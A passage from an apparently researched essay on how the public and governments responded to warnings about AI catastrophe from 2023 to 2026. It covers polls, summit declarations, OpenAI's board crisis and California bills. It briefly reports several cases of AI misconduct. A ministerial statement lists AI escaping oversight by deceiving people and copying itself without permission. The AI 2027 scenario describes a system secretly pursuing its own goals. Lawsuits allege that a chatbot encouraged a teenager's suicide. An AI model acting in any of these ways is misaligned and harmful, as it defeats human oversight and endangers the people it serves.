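The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a menu of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". Each extra demand would also have given someone a reason not to sign. Altman had faulted the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word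 statement hardly contained more nuance, but it also contained nothing specific for him to object to.

The single-sentence statement was also easier to report. Journalists covering the pause letter could focus on propaganda, jobs, Musk or the end of civilisation, but they could print this statement in full, and its subject was extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, was pleased that CNN and the *New York Times* had focused on extinction, and that this time nobody laughed when the question came up at the White House.

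The center also wanted to make the fear respectable. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped to move the subject into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can express without seeming extreme. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously admitted their worries only in private.

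The mix of signatories made the statement harder to dismiss. It included executives, who knew what their companies were building, and professors, who could less easily be suspected of promoting a product. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Their support gave the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war more authority than computer scientists alone could have given it. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

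The extinction statement gave no probability, date or cause, so someone who put the risk at one per cent could sign beside someone who put it at fifty. It also proposed no remedy, so a government that agreed with it would still not have known what to do. The list of signatories couldn't show how common the view was among AI researchers, because it recorded only those who agreed. LeCun and Meta's other leaders did not sign.

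### What Americans told pollsters

On 3 April, within a week of the pause letter's release, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about it. The question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13 per cent opposed it.

Critics complained that the wording favoured the letter, so YouGov ran an experiment between 7 and 11 April, randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question. On 14 April, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults its own version (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*).

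| Poll and wording | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April: over 1,000 leaders want a pause | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: same wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: adds the critics' case | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no arguments at all | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April: leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |

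Support fell by eight points between the two YouGov polls even though the wording was the same. Chance may explain part of the drop, since only about 330 people saw each version in the second poll, which gives a margin of error above five points. The earlier questions also differed. In the first poll, people had just considered whether AI would become more intelligent than humans, which may have made a pause seem more urgent.

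Elsey and Moss attribute their lower figure to more neutral wording. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, without giving the large number of signatories, and included an opposing view from "other technology leaders". Their poll also let people answer that they were neutral, and 20 per cent did. This option accounts for little of the gap, because about as many people had declined to take a side in the second YouGov poll, and among people who did take a side, support was still lower in Elsey and Moss's poll. Adding a counterargument made almost no difference in YouGov's experiment, so its mere presence can't explain the gap either. But YouGov attributed the counterargument to unnamed critics. Perhaps people were more willing to oppose a pause when they heard that other technology leaders opposed it too, as we would expect if people take cues from elites. The samples also differed,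 and nobody has compared the two questions on the same people.

In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. But respondents were endorsing a short pause on unspecified "kinds" of AI, without being told of any drawbacks. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced" pause and 25 per cent opposed it, according to AI Impacts' comparison of polls.

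The answers about extinction varied much more:

- In the first YouGov poll, 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The second poll produced nearly the same total, although it asked about extinction before mentioning a pause and allowed people to answer that it was impossible.
- In the second poll, 44 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity, with no time limit.
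- Rethink Priorities set time limits. Nine per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50.
- When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 per cent chose AI and 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

These results are compatible, since people can be concerned about an outcome because it would be terrible while thinking it unlikely, far off or less likely than nuclear war. Naming a cause also seems to increase the number of people who say they are worried. In the second YouGov poll, 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general and 46 per cent about extinction from AI, even though the first includes the second. Concern about AI was widespread, but its salience was probably low. When Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72 per cent answered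 only a little or not at all.

These polls cannot show how much of this concern the letter caused, because neither pollster had asked the same questions before it. The nearest comparison is with a January survey by Monmouth University, in which 55 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. In April, Rethink Priorities found 70 per cent in favour of such an agency. That difference suggests growing alarm, but another pair of questions suggests the opposite. In January, 41 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and only 9 per cent expected more good. In April, 31 per cent expected more harm and 48 per cent more good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and offered fewer answers to choose from. Such differences between surveys could hide any effect of the letter or create the appearance of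 one.

The warnings of May are easier to assess, because Rethink Priorities asked about daily worry again on 2 and 3 June, just after the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that 59 per cent agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. Yet 68 per cent worried only a little or not at all, compared with 72 per cent in April. A randomly chosen adult in June had a 52 per cent chance of worrying more than one in April, only slightly above even odds. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) found that the most common reason, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more.

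Worry did grow over the next two years, but slowly. By early 2025 the same comparison with April 2023 gave 59 per cent, according to Elsey and Moss's *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025). Because the growth was slow, a single news event was probably not the main cause. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that extinction messages have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't see where they fit into the story. Most of that team work for organisations that try to influence AI policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

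### Do such warnings serve the companies?

One form of this objection is that the warnings are advertising. A product dangerous enough to end the world must also be extraordinarily powerful, so an investor who hears that a chatbot's successors might overpower humanity may conclude that they could also do ordinary work such as accounting. That is plausible, but fear can also hurt a company by putting off customers and attracting regulators, which is why carmakers don't advertise how deadly their cars can be. The polls of 2023 don't show whether the warnings helped the AI companies more than they hurt them.

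The objection also holds only if the people giving the warnings profited from the product. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did, but Hinton had just left Google and Bengio was an academic. The objection applies even less to the pause letter, since the pause would have stopped the leading company from training its next model.

The executives' commercial interest doesn't prove that they were insincere. Hendrycks's account is evidence that they were sincere, because executives who expressed the same fears in private can't have been doing so for publicity, though he organised the statement and so isn't a neutral witness. Whether or not they were sincere, their commercial interest is a good reason to give their word less weight and to look for evidence elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

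A more specific objection is that Altman warned about extinction in order to keep out competitors. He supported licences, which take money and time that large companies can spare more easily than small ones. But these licences were for makers of large, cutting-edge models, so OpenAI would have been among the first to need one, while a small company would have been exempt until it trained something comparable. This defence would fail if governments set the threshold too low, and established companies have the lawyers and experts to influence the details. The suspicion is therefore reasonable when applied to a particular draft law, but it has less force against the extinction statement, which proposed no rule.

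Critics of the pause letter suspected the opposite motive. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, an essay on the letter, argues that a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 would have halted OpenAI while letting its competitors catch up. The pause would have worked that way, since any company below the ceiling could have kept training until it reached it. The suspected motive also fits Musk. His foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* mentions reports from around the time of the extinction statement that Musk would found an AI company. But this motive doesn't explain why thousands of people without AI companies signed the letter.

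Almost any proposal about AI will help one company and hurt another, so one can always find somebody who gains. A better test is whether the companies make sacrifices they could have avoided. They gave up very little by signing the 22-word statement, and they kept training larger models, although in 2026 Amodei publicly called for a slowdown.

### Do they distract from present harms?

The second objection is that the warnings do damage even if they are sincere. The public, the press and governments have limited attention, and whatever they give to a forecast of extinction they take from the people AI is already hurting. Gebru and colleagues made this argument in March, and the journal *Nature* made it in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's judgement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

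Hardly anyone disputes that AI does harm today. The Future of Life Institute's own list includes discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Extinction could still deserve as much attention, because priority depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how certain it is. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. This argument holds only if the risk of extinction is more than negligible, which many critics deny, so the dispute over whether extinction warnings distract from present harms is partly about how likely extinction is.

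Attention is limited, but coverage of AI had grown so much since the launch of ChatGPT that both kinds of risk could get more space, as they did on Swedish opinion pages.

The last step, that concern about extinction comes at the expense of concern about present harms, is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz argues in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that one worry about AI usually strengthens the others. Consistent with this, people in Elsey and Moss's 2025 survey who agreed that AI posed a significant danger were also more likely to be concerned about bias and privacy. But this correlation can't show how a warning affects someone who reads it, since some people may simply distrust AI in every respect.

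Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

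One group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between the group that read about catastrophic risk and the control group.

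| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
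| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

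The headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as expected if people were paying attention. Six of the seven differences in ratings of immediate harm were also increases, including the only clearly significant one, whereas these ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and gives the objection some support. But the drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and whose results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings unlikely. Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't rule out a larger effect in Britain. People in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential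 ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely.

This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. But participants saw a handful of headlines only once and then rated harms listed in the survey, so the study can't show what months of repeated coverage would do or how long the measured effects last. It also can't show which problem people would have named unprompted, and distraction might well mean not thinking of a problem until someone mentions it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

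The experiments also leave out newsrooms and governments, where competition for attention is fiercest. It is easier for a reader to worry about two risks at once than for a legislature to pass bills on both. Gebru and colleagues objected largely to the letter's likely effect on public debate and regulation. To test their objection, researchers would have to compare how much newspaper space, legislative time and public money each kind of risk received before and after spring 2023.

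## Government summits and public campaigns, November 2023 to February 2026

Governments took up the subject within months of the extinction statement. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the US government. Two days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By early 2026 Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order, and 90 countries had endorsed a summit declaration that didn't contain the word "safety". Meanwhile, campaigners took their warnings to a larger and more varied audience than in 2023.

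### Four summits

The 28 countries at Bletchley included the United States and China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from systems that didn't act as intended. They admitted that nobody fully understood what the most advanced models could do. The signatories accepted no binding obligations and didn't mention extinction, and much of the text covers familiar subjects such as privacy and bias. But they acknowledged a kind of danger that the big American newspapers had hardly covered before ChatGPT.

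South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2024). China signed neither the declaration nor the statement. The ministers were more specific than governments had been at Bletchley, listing ways a system might escape human oversight, including by deceiving people and copying itself without permission. Sixteen companies also promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Although the leaders had broadened the agenda, governments were still paying close attention to loss of control.

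France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. The joint statement deals mainly with access to AI, open models, jobs and energy (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety but didn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" (Euronews, 2025). The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

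A year later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In a short section of the declaration on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories endorsed voluntary measures led by industry (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Counts of signatories differ because 88 had endorsed the text by 21 February and others joined later, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

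| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Uses of "safety" in the declaration | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm mentioned | Yes | No | No | No |
| Countries signing | 28 | 10 | 58 | 90 |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |

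(The word counts leave out the declarations' own titles, and the country counts leave out international bodies such as the EU. The Seoul column covers the leaders' declaration, which is about half as long as Bletchley's, so "safety" was actually slightly more frequent in it.)

The hosts' aims explain some of the change. Britain had chosen a narrow subject and a short guest list, while France wanted investment and India wanted poorer countries to have affordable access to AI. A text is also likely to be vague if 90 governments, including those of Iran and Russia, can endorse it. Official texts omit much of what delegates discuss. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that, according to Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, people in the corridors in New Delhi had discussed risks including loss of control "with greater urgency than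 ever". The declarations are therefore better evidence of what governments were willing to announce together than of what their officials believed.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman attended the Bletchley summit. Two weeks later, on 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed him, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of the company's employees threatened to leave. Within five days he had agreed to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were due to leave the board. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) compared the affair to an episode of the satirical television series *Silicon Valley*.

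Because the board had said so little, reporters had to guess its motive, and many settled on safety. A *New York Times* column, reprinted as Portside's *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, presented the affair as at least partly a fight between two visions of AI, which one side had clearly won. Safety was a reasonable guess because the board's stated duty was to humanity, not to investors, and one of the directors who voted against Altman, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, led a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people.

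Later evidence mostly points to a different motive. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision arose from a loss of trust in Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and didn't publish the full report. But people on the other side of the dispute gave similar accounts under oath in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, cited concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo about a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy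 businessperson'*, 2026). Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest. The jury sided with him against Musk, but it wasn't deciding whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

Safety still played a part in the board's decision. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to remove her after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, as Fortune (2024) reported. A board can't check whether a company is being careful if it can't trust what its chief executive says. On this evidence, the directors acted because they distrusted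 Altman, and the possible danger of the technology made that distrust more serious.

The public first heard the simpler version, in which people worried about safety had challenged a popular executive and lost within a week. That probably made "safety" sound like a faction inside the industry. In May 2024 OpenAI broke up Sutskever's team after he and his co-leader, Jan Leike, had resigned, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later the company announced a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member, and Fortune (2024) suggested that his role in overseeing it could attract scrutiny.

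### California's SB 1047

The first big legislative fight over catastrophic risk took place in California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

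The fight became national news partly because both sides were so mixed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Polls commissioned by supporters found large majorities in favour, while one commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support. As with the pause letter, the answers seem to have depended on how pollsters described the proposal, and few voters probably knew the details.

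The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous as expensive ones, and that a law based on size alone might give the public a false sense of security. Critics suspected that he was protecting an important industry, though he may also have believed his argument. Either way, he sided with most of the industry but still chose to justify the veto on safety grounds.

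Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Wiener had called the first bill the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, but he called SB 53 the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A count of official titles containing the word "safe" would therefore miss SB 53, one of the period's main advances in regulating catastrophic AI risk.

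### Vance in Paris and the renamed institute

In his first major policy speech in office, at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories.

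Vance argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a very promising technology, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Altman had met the same suspicion when he asked for licences in 2023, and now the US vice president was voicing it. Vance also promised that AI would never replace human beings, and complained that industry leaders who talked about fears of replacing workers were missing the point.

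The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement (Hallam, 2025, in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*), but for different reasons. Britain cited national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). So a refusal to sign doesn't necessarily show that a government cared less about the danger than those that signed, especially as the statement contained so little about it.

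Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had founded it in 2023 to test advanced models. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the change to economic growth but said that the institute's work "won't change". The institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, complained that the government appeared to be turning away from safety towards national security, UKAuthority reported.

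The new name changed less for catastrophic risk than it seemed to. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that dangers might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country could not ignore this. He explicitly ruled out subjects, such as bias, that critics of the pause letter had wanted governments to put first. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

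By then the word "safety" had opponents with different aims. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue (Richards, 2025). Three Oxford scholars also welcomed the Paris statement's move away from talk of existential threats, but thought the summit had done too little about governing AI (Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*). The business lobby associated the word with regulation, while the scholars associated it with neglect of other harms. Ministers could avoid annoying either group by talking about "security" instead.

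### The campaigns of 2025

Two months after the Paris summit, a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about how AI might overtake humanity. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. In the story, an American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, China steals one of its models, and a later system secretly pursues its own goals. Officials must decide whether to slow down while China is close behind. In one of the two endings, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company pauses, regains control and leaves a small group with enormous power.

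About a million people read the scenario, by the project's own account. A video version by the careers charity 80,000 Hours got several million views on YouTube, many from people who would never have opened a long forecasting report. In a *New York Times* interview in May 2025, three months after his speech about hand-wringing, Vance said he had read the scenario. Asked whether the United States might have to pause development, he said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped. He had at least considered the argument about losing control, but his objection was the same strategic problem the scenario describes.

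In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book expands on the argument Yudkowsky made in TIME in 2023 and is written for readers with no technical background. It calls for an international treaty to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people.

The book entered the *New York Times* non-fiction lists at number seven for combined print and electronic sales and number eight for hardbacks, which shows that it reached ordinary bookshops. It carried endorsements from people outside the field, such as the actor Stephen Fry and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. But the lists rank sales in a single week and don't show how many copies were sold. The authors had encouraged supporters to order early, so many of the first buyers were probably people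 who already agreed with them. Major newspapers and magazines reviewed the book, some of them scathingly, and even hostile reviews described its argument to readers.

The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. At 30 words, it was nearly as short as the 2023 extinction statement, which made no such demand. No head of a leading AI company signed.

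Its signatories were unusually varied. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, about three times as many as had signed the pause letter, though AI was far better known by 2025.

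Who signed the statement may have mattered more than how many did. Most people don't follow computer scientists, and those who distrust professors or Silicon Valley may listen to Bannon or Beck. If people take cues from leaders on their own side, a warning from both sides should reach further and be harder for either party to dismiss. This is untested, because no study has followed the same people before and after the statement. Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. A campaign group commissioned the poll, which measured people's concern rather than how prominent the issue was in their minds.

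### Did attention decline?

Downs expected public enthusiasm for solving a problem to fade once people understood the cost. These years seem at first to fit his decline stage well. Governments recognized the danger in 2023, announced institutes and made promises, then found that serious rules might slow a profitable industry. By 2026 they had moved on to other aspects of AI.

But Downs was describing the public, and the public doesn't seem to have lost interest. Pew Research Center, which uses probability samples, regularly asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who said they were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. Elsey and Moss found that daily worry about AI grew slightly between 2023 and early 2025. Some of this concern was about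 jobs and children, so these figures don't show that fear of catastrophe persisted to the same degree. Still, they would probably have dropped if people had been getting bored or discouraged, as Downs expected.

Attention is harder to assess. For 2024 and 2025 there seems to be no published count of news about catastrophic risk comparable to the one that Ryazanov and colleagues made for the launch of ChatGPT. The figures that do exist cover AI in general:

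- Stanford University's AI Index found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21 per cent from 2023 to 2024.
- Google searches for "AI" were well above their 2023 level by the second half of 2025.
- The share of Americans who told Pew that they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from about a quarter in 2022 to nearly half in 2025.

None of these measures suggests a decline, but all of them could have risen while catastrophic risk received less attention, because new products and record investments also get people talking about AI. Attention to AI in general and attention to catastrophic risk diverged in the summit texts, and the same could have happened in the news. A best-selling book and a statement with 100,000 signatures make a collapse of interest unlikely, but coverage could still have fallen between the busy months.

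Governments' behaviour doesn't fit the cycle neatly either. In the 1985 test of Downs's theory, activity in US federal organisations peaked with public concern or soon afterwards. On AI safety, the most prominent governments toned down their language while concern stayed close to its highest recorded level. American states were moving the other way. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, that December. The British institute has survived, which matches Downs's remark that agencies created at the peak usually outlast it. This is weak support, because governments rarely close new agencies within two years, whatever the public thinks.

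In this period, the theory's decline stage describes summit declarations and ministers' speeches much better than it describes public opinion. The theory could still hold for the public if the decline there started later, and the evidence up to February 2026 doesn't rule that out.

### Competition and commercial interest

A competing explanation is that governments changed their priorities for their own reasons, mainly competition with China and the money to be made from AI. If so, nobody needed to persuade voters that the danger had passed. Governments can ignore a worry that most people share if few of them vote on it, and AI was a common concern but a low priority for voters.

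In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost. The release wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology companies. At the Paris summit, which opened two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said "we're in the race", and the European Commission announced that its investment programme had reached 200 billion euros, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). CSIS concluded that AI had increasingly become a source of geopolitical competition instead of a reason for countries to cooperate. In New Delhi a year later, an Indian minister said he expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other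 countries to build on American technology. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

Companies changed their message too. Altman had asked the US Senate to introduce licensing in May 2023, but in Paris he told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", adding that it was for them to decide. He may have changed his mind, or gained a better sense of which audience had power. Either way, politicians who wanted fewer rules no longer had to contradict the industry's best-known executive.

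Competition was already intense in 2023, so it can't explain the change on its own. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year before Bletchley, yet both countries signed the declaration there. China later signed the Paris statement, which the United States refused to sign. By 2025, investments were larger, Chinese models were stronger and, above all, Britain and the United States had new leaders. Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Trump had replaced Biden in January 2025. The change of president had the clearest effect, since Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his term. AI was a minor subject in both election campaigns, so neither result shows that voters wanted less attention to its dangers.

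The evidence favours the rival reading over a decline in public interest, at least for national governments, but the two could still be connected. If many more people had ranked AI among their most important problems, it might have been politically risky for Vance to mock safety and for Newsom to use his veto. Because few people did, both men were free to weigh other interests. On Downs's account, the public would have to rediscover the danger before official attention returned. On the rival reading, the public was already worried, and governments would return to the subject once voters gave it a higher priority or the danger began to threaten national security or business.

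## Jobs, children and data centres as sources of concern

While governments toned down their language about catastrophe, many people began to see AI as a threat to their work, their children, and the land and electricity supply where they lived. Some campaigners hoped that these worries would also win support for rules to prevent catastrophe.

### Job losses

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. He had spent the day on stage promoting a model that could write software, and he acknowledged the contradiction. He also suggested a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he said was against his own economic interest.

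Most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs when Amodei warned that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 75 per cent had predicted before 2025 that this would happen over the next ten years. The figure was 73 per cent in 2025 and 79 per cent in 2026, so his forecast can't have created the expectation, though it may have helped it grow. Among adults under 30, whose jobs Amodei had singled out, the figure rose from 62 to 75 per cent. That rise may reflect warnings like his, or young people's own experience of looking for work.

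Fewer people expected AI to harm their own prospects. In a Pew survey of American workers that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 32 per cent thought AI would mean fewer opportunities for them personally.

The predicted surge in unemployment had not arrived by July 2026. That month, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Fortune, 2026). This doesn't refute Amodei's five-year prediction, which runs until 2030. But much of the worry about jobs, like the worry about extinction, concerned something that had not yet happened, although unemployment is more familiar, since most people know someone who has lost a job.

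### Chatbots and teenage suicide

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. OpenAI denied responsibility.

The Raine case fits the definition of a focusing event much better than the launch of ChatGPT does. A boy had died, the case suggested a danger to other teenagers, and most politicians learned of it from the same news reports as everyone else. Within weeks, both families testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In October, California passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

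Trippenbach and colleagues also found a response in Google search data, which show only relative volumes. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only with the suicide stories of late August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout, but this is less informative, because someone alarmed by the extinction statement had little reason to search for that phrase.

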